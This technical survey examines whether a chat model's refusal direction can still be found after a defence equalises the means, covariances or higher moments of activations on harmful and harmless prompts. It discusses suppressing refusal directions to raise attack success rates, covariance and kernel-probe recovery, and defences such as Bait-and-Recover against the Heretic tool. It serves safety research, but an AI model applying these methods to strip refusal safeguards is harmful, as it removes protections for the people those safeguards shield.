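# Recovering refusal subspaces after moment matching: what second-order, higher-moment and kernel methods can find

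## What moment matching hides and what counts as recovery

Moment matching adjusts two groups of data until chosen averages, called moments, agree. The simplest version equalises the means. Stronger versions also equalise the variances and covariances, and some go on to match averages of products of three or more coordinates. In research on language model safety, the two groups are usually a chat model's internal states when it processes harmful requests and its internal states when it processes harmless ones. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and the difference between the two group means often points along a direction that controls the refusal. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute that direction and interfere with it.

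A defender might respond by training or editing the model so that the two groups have the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. Comparing means is then no longer useful. But two groups with the same mean and covariance can be either easy to tell apart or identical, so matching these moments does not by itself make refusal hard to locate. Judging such a defence requires working out which case it has produced, and being clear about what would count as "finding" refusal.

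### Activations and their moments

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector, called an activation, for each token position. Below, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the activation at one fixed layer and position. The width $d$ ranges from 896 to 5,376 across the 13 language models in *MANCE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, which means editing representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen label from them. The examples below use $d = 4{,}096$.

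Each prompt contributes one activation, so a set of harmful prompts gives one cloud of points and a set of harmless prompts gives another. Let $y = 1$ stand for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless. The mean of each cloud and the refusal direction are

$$\mu_y = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y], \qquad r = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the main evidence that such a direction controls refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged over 128 training prompts of each kind, computed one candidate $r$ for every layer and every token position after the user's instruction, and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 450 prompts of each kind at the last token, and divides $r$ by its length so that only the direction remains. Reblitz-Richardson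 (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, instead groups prompts by the model's behaviour, contrasting requests it refuses with requests it complies with. Grouping by behaviour matches grouping by harmfulness only to the extent that the model refuses the harmful prompts and no others.

The covariance matrix of a group is

$$\Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu_y)(x-\mu_y)^\top \mid y\big].$$

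Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row $i$, column $j$ records how far coordinates $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together. Third and fourth moments continue the pattern with products of three and four coordinates:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k \mid y], \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l \mid y].$$

For a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, the third moment measures lopsidedness (skew) and the fourth is large when extreme values are common. For a Gaussian, these moments are 0 and 3. In 4,096 dimensions there are about 8.4 million distinct covariances, 11.5 billion third moments and 12 trillion fourth moments, so matching the higher orders entry by entry is impractical.

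In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) give the general condition for matching up to order $N$, which is that each class has the same moments as the pooled data at every order from 1 to $N$. No polynomial classifier of degree $N$ can then beat a constant guess, provided the loss is convex in the classifier's score. Equal means and covariances are the case $N = 2$. Their method QLEACE achieves this by applying a different transformation to each class, and it does not constrain third or higher moments.

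### Three examples on a line

Three pairs of one-dimensional distributions, A, B and C, cover most of the cases that can arise when two groups have the same mean and variance. In each pair, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1.

In example A both groups are Gaussian. A mean and a variance determine a Gaussian, so once these match, the groups have the same distribution and no method can separate them with any amount of data.

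In example B the harmless group is the standard Gaussian $N(0,1)$, where the second number is the variance. The harmful group is an equal mixture of $N(0.8,\,0.36)$ and $N(-0.8,\,0.36)$. Its variance is $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$, and its symmetry makes the mean, the third moment and every other odd moment zero. The fourth moment is

$$0.8^4 + 6\,(0.8^2)(0.36) + 3\,(0.36)^2 = 2.18,$$

against 3 for the Gaussian. Compared with a Gaussian, the mixture has fewer points near zero, more at middling distances and fewer far out. The best possible classifier calls a point harmful when its absolute value lies between about 0.59 and 1.85. With groups of equal size it is right about 56% of the time.

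In example C, one group takes the value 1/7 (about 0.143) with probability 0.98 and −7 with probability 0.02. The other group is its mirror image. Both means are zero because $0.98 \times 1/7 = 0.02 \times 7$, yet a threshold at zero puts 98% of points in the right group.

| Example | Third moments | Fourth moments | Best single threshold | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 50% | 50% |
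| B | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2.18 | 52% | 56% |
| C | −6.86 and 6.86 | 48.0 and 48.0 | 98% | 100% |

An analyst who checks only third moments will miss B, and one who checks only fourth moments will miss C. The 100% in the last row is possible because the two groups in C share no values.

Example C is consistent with the theorem in *LEACE* (2023), the paper behind the most widely used linear erasure method, because the theorem does not cover the plain error rate. *LEACE* proves that two classes have equal means exactly when no linear predictor can beat a constant one under losses that are convex in the predictor's output, such as the logistic loss. Under those losses, a confident error on the point at −7 adds at least as much loss as all the small gains at 0.143 remove. The error rate is not convex, so a threshold at zero can beat a constant predictor on it, even though the paper's abstract describes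 the method as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when class means are equal, a linear probe (a classifier trained to predict a label from activations) that minimises a strictly convex loss gives every point the same score, so such a probe would not detect the difference between the classes in example C.

Accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100% in this way. If the common value has probability $p$, the rare one must be $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ standard deviations from the mean, so 99.9% accuracy needs outliers about 32 standard deviations out. That makes C an extreme case, and a histogram along the right line would reveal it immediately. But it shows that a threshold can work even when the means are equal.

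### Four questions about what is left

"Recovering" refusal after moment matching can mean showing that the two distributions still differ, showing that the difference lies in a few dimensions, estimating those dimensions from the available prompts, or showing that changing the activation along them changes whether the model refuses. People who disagree about whether a defence works may be using different meanings of recovery.

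Total variation distance answers the question about difference. For densities $f_1$ and $f_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \int |f_1(x) - f_0(x)|\,dx ,$$

and the best possible classifier on groups of equal size is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. The distance is 0 in A, about 0.12 in B and 1 in C. Equal means and covariances place no useful limit on it, as the three examples show between them. Adding a few more moments would not close the gap either: *EMPEROR* (2025), a paper on representing distributions by their moments, notes that a finite list of moments need not identify the distribution, and that high-order moments are extremely sensitive to tails and sampling noise.

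For the question about dimension, statisticians have a precise object, the central subspace. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, trace it to work by Ker-Chau Li and R. Dennis Cook in the 1990s. Take a matrix $B$ with $d$ rows and a few columns, and suppose that

$$y \perp\!\!\!\perp x \mid B^\top x .$$

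If the rest of the activation adds no information about the label once the few numbers in $B^\top x$ are known, the columns of $B$ span a dimension reduction subspace. The central subspace is the intersection of all such subspaces, provided that this intersection is itself one of them. Zhang, Mai and Zou (2020) treat the case of class labels in *The Maximum Separation Subspace in Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Categorical Response*. If the classes have identical distributions, as in example A, the central subspace has dimension 0. If it has dimension $d$, no linear reduction to fewer dimensions keeps all the information about the label.

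Large differences can also be spread across many coordinates. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates are independent and each follows example B, so the means and covariances match. A rule that pools the weak evidence from every coordinate makes fewer than one error in a billion. But the central subspace is the whole space, so there is no "refusal subspace" of five or ten dimensions for an analyst to find.

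A central subspace can also fail to exist. Zhang, Mai and Zou give a two-dimensional example in which both coordinates always have the same sign, and that sign is the label. Either coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, so each axis is sufficient, but the two axes meet only at the origin. Two analysts could therefore return perpendicular directions and both be right. This matters for activations because a model may well encode the same information redundantly. The problem cannot arise if the activations have convex support, meaning that every point between two possible activations is also possible.

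Evidence that a subspace is separating, meaning that harmful and harmless activations can be told apart in it, does not show that it is causal, meaning that changing it alters whether the model refuses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two can differ, using a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to them. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common. Deleting 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting a larger shared set of 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe flipped 6%,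 and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Although the probe was accurate throughout, most of the information it used had little to do with the model's answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer tokens changed the model's prediction, although probes recovered little count information from those tokens. Both studies concern tasks other than refusal. Reblitz-Richardson did study refusal, and estimated that about three-quarters of its causal input in OLMo-3 lies outside a subspace that separates moral from neutral text. That estimate comes from one model and 42 pairs of matched requests, and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to draw on moral content much more broadly.

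The one firm link between separation and causation is that a model can use a concept only if its internal states carry statistical information about it, as *LEACE* points out. A weak probe doesn't prove that this information is absent, as examples B and C show. The link doesn't limit what outside intervention can do. Pushing activations along a direction in which they never normally vary might also cause refusals, and no comparison of harmful with harmless prompts would reveal that direction.

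### One hidden direction among 4,096

The question about estimation needs a harder setting than a line. Place example B in a 4,096-dimensional space as follows. Harmless activations are standard Gaussian in every direction. Harmful activations are standard Gaussian too, except along one unit vector $v$, chosen at random and unknown to the analyst, where they follow the mixture from B. Write $q$ for the density of that mixture and $\gamma$ for the standard Gaussian density on the 4,095 directions perpendicular to $v$. The density of the harmful group is the product of the two:

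$$p_1(x) = \gamma\big(x - (v^\top x)\,v\big)\; q(v^\top x).$$

*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) contains the same construction in different notation. Searching for $v$ is an instance of non-Gaussian component analysis, the problem of finding a hidden direction along which otherwise Gaussian data are not Gaussian.

The standard Gaussian background's zero mean and identity covariance are not restrictive assumptions. Once a defence has given both groups the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, an analyst can give both groups these values by applying $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$ to all the data. Ghojogh and colleagues give the rule for converting a central subspace between the two sets of coordinates, so a subspace found after the transformation can be converted back. It is less realistic to assume that everything apart from $v$ is Gaussian.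 In a real model many other directions will be non-Gaussian, most of them for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The first two questions have clear answers for the hidden-direction version of B. The distributions differ, with the same total variation distance of 0.12 as on the line, and the central subspace is the line through $v$, which has dimension one. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) restates a theorem that seems to make it easy to find a direction along which they differ. Let $m_n$ be the average of $\|x\|^n$ under one of the distributions, and suppose the moments grow slowly enough that $\sum_n m_n^{-1/n}$ is infinite, as it is for a Gaussian. If the two distributions have the same projections onto a set of lines with positive measure, they are the same distribution. Two different distributions that meet this condition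 therefore differ along almost every line, so a randomly chosen line should reveal the difference.

It does, in principle. Along a unit vector $u$, the fourth moment of the harmful group is

$$3 - 0.82\,(u^\top v)^4 .$$

Along $v$, the gap is 0.82, and an analyst who knew $v$ could detect it with a few hundred harmful prompts. But a random direction $u$ in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $v$, so the average gap along $u$ is about 0.00000015. The gap exists along nearly every direction but is almost always too small to measure.

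So an analyst has to search, and the search can fail for two reasons. There may be too few prompts for any method, or there may be enough in principle but far fewer than every known fast method needs. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, used hidden-direction constructions to prove that this second kind of gap exists for a broad class of algorithms that estimate averages over the data. Matching more moments makes the search harder. In the standard formulation in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024), the number of samples a powerful family of algorithms needs rises with both the dimension and the order of the first moment that differs, which is four in example B.

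### Matching in a sample and in the population

The discussion so far concerns populations, meaning the distributions that an endless supply of prompts would produce, but a defender has only a finite set of prompts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that linear erasure estimates the moments from the data used to fit it, so its guarantee holds on that sample and does not automatically extend to unseen data.

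In high dimensions the shortfall can be large. If two groups of 128 prompts, the number Arditi and colleagues used, are drawn from the same standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone will put their sample means about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/128} = 8$ standard deviations apart. An analyst who trusted the formula for $r$ would report a long refusal direction where none exists. If a defender then shifted one group until the sample means matched exactly, the shift would correct for noise and so move the population means about eight standard deviations apart. New prompts would fall into two clusters with almost no overlap. An eraser that applies one fixed transformation to every prompt, as LEACE does, cannot create a difference in this way, though it can fail to remove all of an existing one.

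Covariance estimates are worse, because a sample covariance matrix from 128 prompts has rank at most 127 and so assigns zero variance to at least 3,969 of the 4,096 dimensions. Matching two such matrices therefore constrains very little of the space. The derivation of QLEACE assumes full-rank covariance matrices, which require at least 4,097 prompts per group at this width, and even full rank does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

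A probe may still predict the label after erasure because the method could never have removed the remaining difference, or because a moment was badly estimated. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) separates these two causes for erasers that delete one direction after another. For a moment-matching defence, one can check for estimation error by recomputing the means and covariances on prompts that the defender did not use. If they differ between classes on those prompts, an ordinary comparison of means or covariances may succeed, so a successful attack is not evidence of differences in higher moments.

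Real activations may make the problem easier for both sides than a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian does. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective dimension of activations at the token just before the reply begins and got values between 8 and 15 in four models. The measure is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes. In a Gaussian with exactly 15 dimensions, the spurious gap of 8 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.5. But the participation ratio gives most weight to directions with high variance, and the same paper reports that OLMo-3's refusal direction lies in the lowest tenth of dimensions ranked by variance. A search limited to the dominant 15 directions could therefore miss it, so the 4,096-dimensional case remains a reasonable worst case to plan for.

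### Matching at one position and at all of them

A claim that a defence equalised the moments is also incomplete unless it specifies the layers and token positions, because a model has an activation at each of them and different positions encode different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the last token of the user's instruction mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, while the chat-format tokens that follow encode whether the model is about to refuse. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead the model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses this split in its measurements, taking a harmfulness direction from 100 prompts of each kind at the last instruction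 token and a refusal direction from 128 of each kind at the last token before the reply. A defence that equalised moments only at that final token could leave the difference at the instruction token fully visible.

Matching every position separately is still weaker than matching them together. Suppose one coordinate at an early position and one at a late position are both standard Gaussian in both groups, but the two numbers are always equal in the harmful group and independent in the harmless group. Either position alone looks the same in both groups, as in example A, but the covariance between the two positions is 1 in the harmful group and 0 in the harmless group. Attention in a language model combines information across positions, so the model itself could use this difference.

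Layers raise a similar problem, because each one applies nonlinear functions to the previous layer's output. If a layer takes the absolute value of the coordinate in example B, the group means, which were equal before, become 0.80 for the harmless group and 0.85 for the harmful group.

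## How chat models separate harmful from harmless prompts before any defence

How much a moment-matching defence hides depends on how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless activations lies in the means, the covariances and higher moments. Researchers have studied the means closely since 2024, but they have measured covariances far less often, and mostly for concepts other than refusal.

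### The single-direction result and its limits

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction with a strong effect on refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing this direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refuse far fewer, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

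This shows that a direction computed from the means can be enough to control refusal. Other directions might also work, and the groups may differ in more than their means. The same paper contains a hint that models can also refuse through another mechanism. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 61% to 80% of the time on three Llama 2 models without their default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but only 4% to 23% of the time with it. That prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that the altered models still followed this instruction. On three Qwen models, whose shorter default prompt has no such guidance, the attack succeeded 75% to 84% of the time with or without the prompt.

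In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of using the mean difference in activations. They wanted directions that make refusal steadily more likely when strengthened and leave replies to harmless prompts unchanged when suppressed. The directions they found in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models had fewer side effects than the mean difference. For example, suppressing the mean difference lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. The mean difference therefore seems to include content unrelated to refusal.

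They also found whole families of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the cone is

$$\Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

and every direction in it affects refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a direction would work against refusal. The cone spans a causal subspace of several dimensions, of which the mean difference gives at most one.

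Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this condition. They also cite concurrent work by Wenbo Pan and colleagues (2025), who found multiple refusal directions by studying how representations shift during safety training.

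### How several directions would show up in the covariance

If different harmful prompts move activations in different directions, the covariances will differ as well as the means. Suppose a harmful prompt adds a shift $s$ to an activation that otherwise follows the harmless distribution, and that $s$ varies between prompts independently of the rest. Then

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[s], \qquad \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0 = \mathrm{Cov}(s).$$

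A shift that is the same for every harmful prompt changes only the mean. Now suppose half the harmful prompts have shift $a$ and half have shift $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and each is two standard deviations long. The mean difference is $(a+b)/2$, and the covariance difference is

$$\tfrac14 (a-b)(a-b)^\top .$$

The variance along $a-b$ rises from 1 to 3, although the means are equal along that direction. A defence that equalised the means would leave two clusters of harmful prompts on either side of the harmless centre. If it then rescaled the harmful group to restore a variance of 1, the clusters would sit at ±0.82 with a variance of 0.33 each, which is almost exactly example B.

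Concept cones describe how a model responds to interventions, so they do not establish that real activations have this structure. The calculation concerns how activations vary across ordinary prompts, which one would have to measure separately, for instance by comparing mean differences for different kinds of harmful request.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reported that the mean difference for harmfulness also differs from the one for refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found the same separation in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026). They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar benign one, in six languages. They computed a harm direction from harmful and benign prompts at the input, and a refusal direction from refused and answered prompts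 at the point where the model gives its verdict. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer.

The harm direction predicted refusal only weakly. At the best layer, refused and answered prompts differed along it by 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 68% accuracy if both groups are Gaussian with equal variance. Yet strengthening the harm direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. The refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals, which partly conflicts with the 2025 result that steering along it tended to produce them. The difference may reflect the model's architecture or its written reasoning.

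The harm direction was also longer in English (37.4) than in the five Indian languages (22 to 25), though the directions were closely aligned (cosines of about 0.9 or higher). If a defender equalised the means over a mixture of languages, the means within each language could still differ. A mixed set of harmful prompts could also have a different variance along the shared direction.

### Why a probe can disagree with the mean difference

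A linear probe trained on the same activations often points in a different direction from the mean difference. This can look like evidence of information beyond the means, but it has a simpler explanation. If both groups have covariance $\Sigma$ and are Gaussian, the best linear classifier uses the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

known as the covariance-whitened difference. It gives less weight to coordinates in which both groups vary widely.

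Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1 within each group. The group means differ by 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, which is one standard deviation in each. The mean difference $(4, 1)$ points mostly along the first coordinate, whereas the whitened difference $(0.25, 1)$ points mostly along the second. The angle between them is 62°. With groups of equal size, classifying along the mean difference gives about 70% accuracy, and classifying along the whitened difference gives 76%.

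Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured almost the same angle, 63°, in the final layer of Qwen3-1.7B, using 147 questions that the model declined to answer and 402 that it answered wrongly. About 96% of the length of the mean difference lay in the plane of the two axes along which the wrong answers varied most, compared with 47% for the probe direction. Kazei found that the probe direction approximated the whitened difference. The mean difference also included content about topics and current dates. These refusals came from missing knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether the direction matches the one for safety refusals.

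How far the two directions can differ depends on how unequal the variances are. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove that the directions coincide exactly when the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the within-group covariance, and that the cosine between them is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. A sharper classical lower bound is $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which the two-coordinate example attains with $\kappa = 16$ and a cosine of $8/17 \approx 0.47$. When $\kappa$ is 10,000, the cosine can be as low as 0.02.

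Pham and colleagues compared the two directions on safety refusal and found that the whitened difference gave less control, although in theory it separates the prompts better. Suppressing the mean difference gave attack success rates of 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and 88% on Gemma-2-27B, while suppressing the whitened difference gave 6% and 1%. They suggest that reliable covariance estimates need many more samples. With the 128 prompts of each kind used in their main refusal experiments, the inverse covariance gives the most weight to the thousands of directions in which the sample shows no variation. The low rates may therefore reflect a bad estimate of the whitened difference more than the effect of the true one.

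When the means are equal, the whitened difference is also zero. Two groups that differ only in their means can therefore still produce a large angle between a probe and the mean difference. The angle does matter if a defender deletes only the direction a probe has found. At 63°, that deletion would leave about 89% of the length of the mean difference.

### Evidence for differences in covariance

Pham and colleagues give a theoretical argument that differences in covariance should exist. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They model an activation as

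$$x = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k v_k + \varepsilon, \qquad f_k \mid y \sim N(\mu_{y,k},\, \sigma_{y,k}^2),$$

where $v_k$ is the unit direction of feature $k$, $f_k$ is its strength, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions. The features are independent within each group. A feature can differ between groups in its mean strength, its variance or both, and the total variance gap is

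$$\Delta = \sum_k (\sigma_{1,k}^2 - \sigma_{0,k}^2).$$

Their method multiplies the activation by a random matrix to produce a longer vector, then applies a function that shrinks negative numbers by a factor $s$ and leaves positive ones alone. This function is a straight line plus a multiple of the absolute value. The average absolute value of a centred Gaussian grows with its variance, so a variance difference in the original space becomes a mean difference in the larger one. In the limit of many random projections, they prove that the squared length of this additional mean difference is at least

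$$(1-s)^2\left(\frac{c^2\Delta^2}{8} - \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{4}\right),$$

where $r$ is the original mean difference and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the spread of the activations.

The bound is most informative when the means are equal, because the negative term then disappears. But it assumes unequal variances rather than deriving them from superposition. Its variance gap is a sum, so an increase in one feature's variance can cancel a decrease in another's and leave $\Delta = 0$ even though the covariances differ. Every feature in the model is Gaussian, so each group is too, and a defence that equalised both means and covariances would make the groups identical, as in example A. The argument therefore supports looking for covariance differences after the means match, but gives no reason to expect differences in higher moments.

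The experiments leave the mechanism uncertain. On safety refusal, the expanded space raised attack success rates by 1 to 6 percentage points across five models compared with a method based on means, such as from 84% to 90% on Gemma 2 9B. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether harmful and harmless prompts had different covariances in those models. For six other concepts, they computed the Fisher ratio, which is the squared mean difference relative to the spread within groups. At the strongest regularisation, the ratio rose in the expanded space for three concepts and fell for three, while at weaker settings it rose for four and fell for two. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it fell from 2,867 to 2,076, yet steering still worked well. Under their theory's assumptions, the ratio never falls, so either the assumptions fail for these activations or the estimates are too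 noisy, as they caution.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariance mainly as a filter. For each concept they compute a scatter matrix around a common centre,

$$S_y = \Sigma_y + \delta_y\delta_y^\top,$$

where $\delta_y$ is the distance and direction from that centre to the mean of group $y$. They subtract a weighted average of the other groups' matrices, keep the leading directions of the result and project the target's mean displacement onto them. The method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four domains: assorted topics, personality, emotion and truthfulness. None of these is refusal.

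In a test with ten topical concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. Without the filter, the cosine between the mean displacement and the topic direction reached 0.85, and steering scores fell by 46%. With the filter, the cosine was 0.07 and the scores fell by 12%. Refusal researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so their mean differences could also contain topic and style.

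The scatter matrix normally mixes variance with differences in means. With only two groups, however, $\delta_1 = -\delta_0$, so the mean terms cancel if the subtraction has weight 1, leaving $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$. The leading directions of this matrix could therefore reveal a covariance difference after a defence had equalised the means. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) uses a similar idea. The steering vector would still be zero, because the method projects the mean displacement, which the defence would have removed.

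Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tested for a covariance difference directly, using hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. They took 100 tweets of each kind, averaged the final-layer activations over each tweet and reduced them to 50 dimensions. Their statistic was

$$\tilde F = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0 \rVert_F}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \Sigma_1 \rVert_F + \lVert \Sigma_0 \rVert_F\big)},$$

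where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recomputed it.

The group means barely differed. The covariance statistic was 0.416 in GPT-OSS-20B ($p = 0.025$) and 0.492 in BERT-large ($p = 0.130$). By contrast, sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare gave values above 1.2 in both models ($p < 0.001$). Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither means nor covariances reliably signal hate speech in these models.

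The shuffling matters because covariance estimates from 100 examples are noisy. Two samples of 100 from the same Gaussian with eight effective dimensions would give a value of about 0.41. Ponde and colleagues also report that the covariance term accounts for 93% to 94% of the estimated divergence between hateful and other tweets. But two samples of this size from the same 50-dimensional Gaussian would give about 96%, so the high share isn't evidence that the covariances differ. With so little data, the test could also miss a modest difference, especially one outside the 50 dimensions used.

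Hate speech also differs from a harmful request. Someone can ask for dangerous help in polite language, and chat models are specifically trained to recognise such requests. The same test would be easy to run on harmful and harmless prompts, but because their means differ, the analyst should centre each group on its own mean before shuffling. Otherwise, part of the mean difference will show up as variance in the shuffled groups.

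### What nonlinear probes add

A linear probe scores an activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates. A polynomial probe of degree two also uses squares and products,

$$b + w^\top x + x^\top A x,$$

which lets it use differences in variance and covariance. The matrix $A$ has as many distinct entries as a covariance matrix, so such a probe needs either a great deal of data or a restricted form of $A$. A kernel probe instead compares an activation with stored training examples and can draw boundaries of almost any shape. Matching means and covariances defeats a degree-two probe, by the theorem of Quirke and Belrose, but need not defeat a kernel probe.

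*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) compares linear and kernel probes for detecting harmful prompts. Its defence blocks prompts using a random forest, which takes a vote among small decision trees. The forest's inputs are the strength of the refusal direction at each layer and probe scores from several layers and token positions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for different versions, so lower is better. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains attempts to override a model's instructions.

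| Model | Test set | No defence | One refusal direction | Several refusal directions | One direction and linear probes | One direction and kernel probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MalwareGen | 91 | 89 | 29 | 61 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PromptInject | 50 | 52 | 53 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MalwareGen | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PromptInject | 43 | 44 | 32 | 18 | 18 |
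| Gemma-3-12B | MalwareGen | 24 | 21 | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PromptInject | 50 | 54 | 53 | 29 | 40 |

Kernel probes made a large difference only for malware requests to the smallest model, where they reduced the requests' success rate from 61% to 4%. Elsewhere they were at most two points better than linear probes, and on Gemma-3-12B they were worse on both test sets. For those malware requests, adding more mean-difference directions had already reduced the rate from 89% to 29%, so the added directions captured much of what a single direction missed. These rates measure a complete defence, including its blocking threshold, rather than probe accuracy. Even with linear probes, the defence's random forest can combine their scores nonlinearly.

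A large difference in means can mask a difference in covariance, so a small gain from nonlinear probes does not show that the covariances are equal. Suppose that along one direction harmless activations follow $N(0,1)$ and harmful ones follow $N(3,4)$. The best single threshold and the best quadratic rule are both right about 85.4% of the time, with the quadratic rule ahead by only 0.02 percentage points. If a defence then removes the mean difference by shifting the harmful group to $N(0,4)$, the best threshold's accuracy falls to 58% and the quadratic rule's to 66%. A nonlinear probe therefore has to be trained on the defended model's own activations to show what it can recover from that model.

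## Defences that corrupt the estimate of the refusal direction

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot stop anyone from comparing its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, but can alter the weights so that the comparison gives a misleading estimate of the refusal direction. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 do this. They leave the two means different, sometimes more different than before, but are designed to make the difference a poor guide to how the model refuses. An attacker's estimate is then biased rather than noisy, so collecting more prompts does not correct it.

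An older defence, *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove information instead. It was meant to stop attackers from restoring harmful abilities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three parts of the training objective. The first makes the model worse at generating harmful text, the second preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes the activations of harmful text towards random noise. Nothing in the objective makes harmful and harmless activations alike, because the target is noise rather than the distribution of harmless activations. Rosati and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance (the first two principal components). Harmful activations were far less spread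 out than in models with other defences, but one component still separated them from harmless ones.

### Lowering the Fisher ratio and repairing the signal

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) defends against attackers who use Heretic, a public tool that estimates the refusal direction from the difference in means and then searches automatically for weight edits that reduce refusals. The search limits how much the edits may change the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, measured by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after editing, which is zero when they are identical.

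The defence tries to lower a version of the Fisher ratio, computed from activations at the last token of the prompt:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_y$ adds up the variances of all coordinates, so the denominator is the total variance of both groups.

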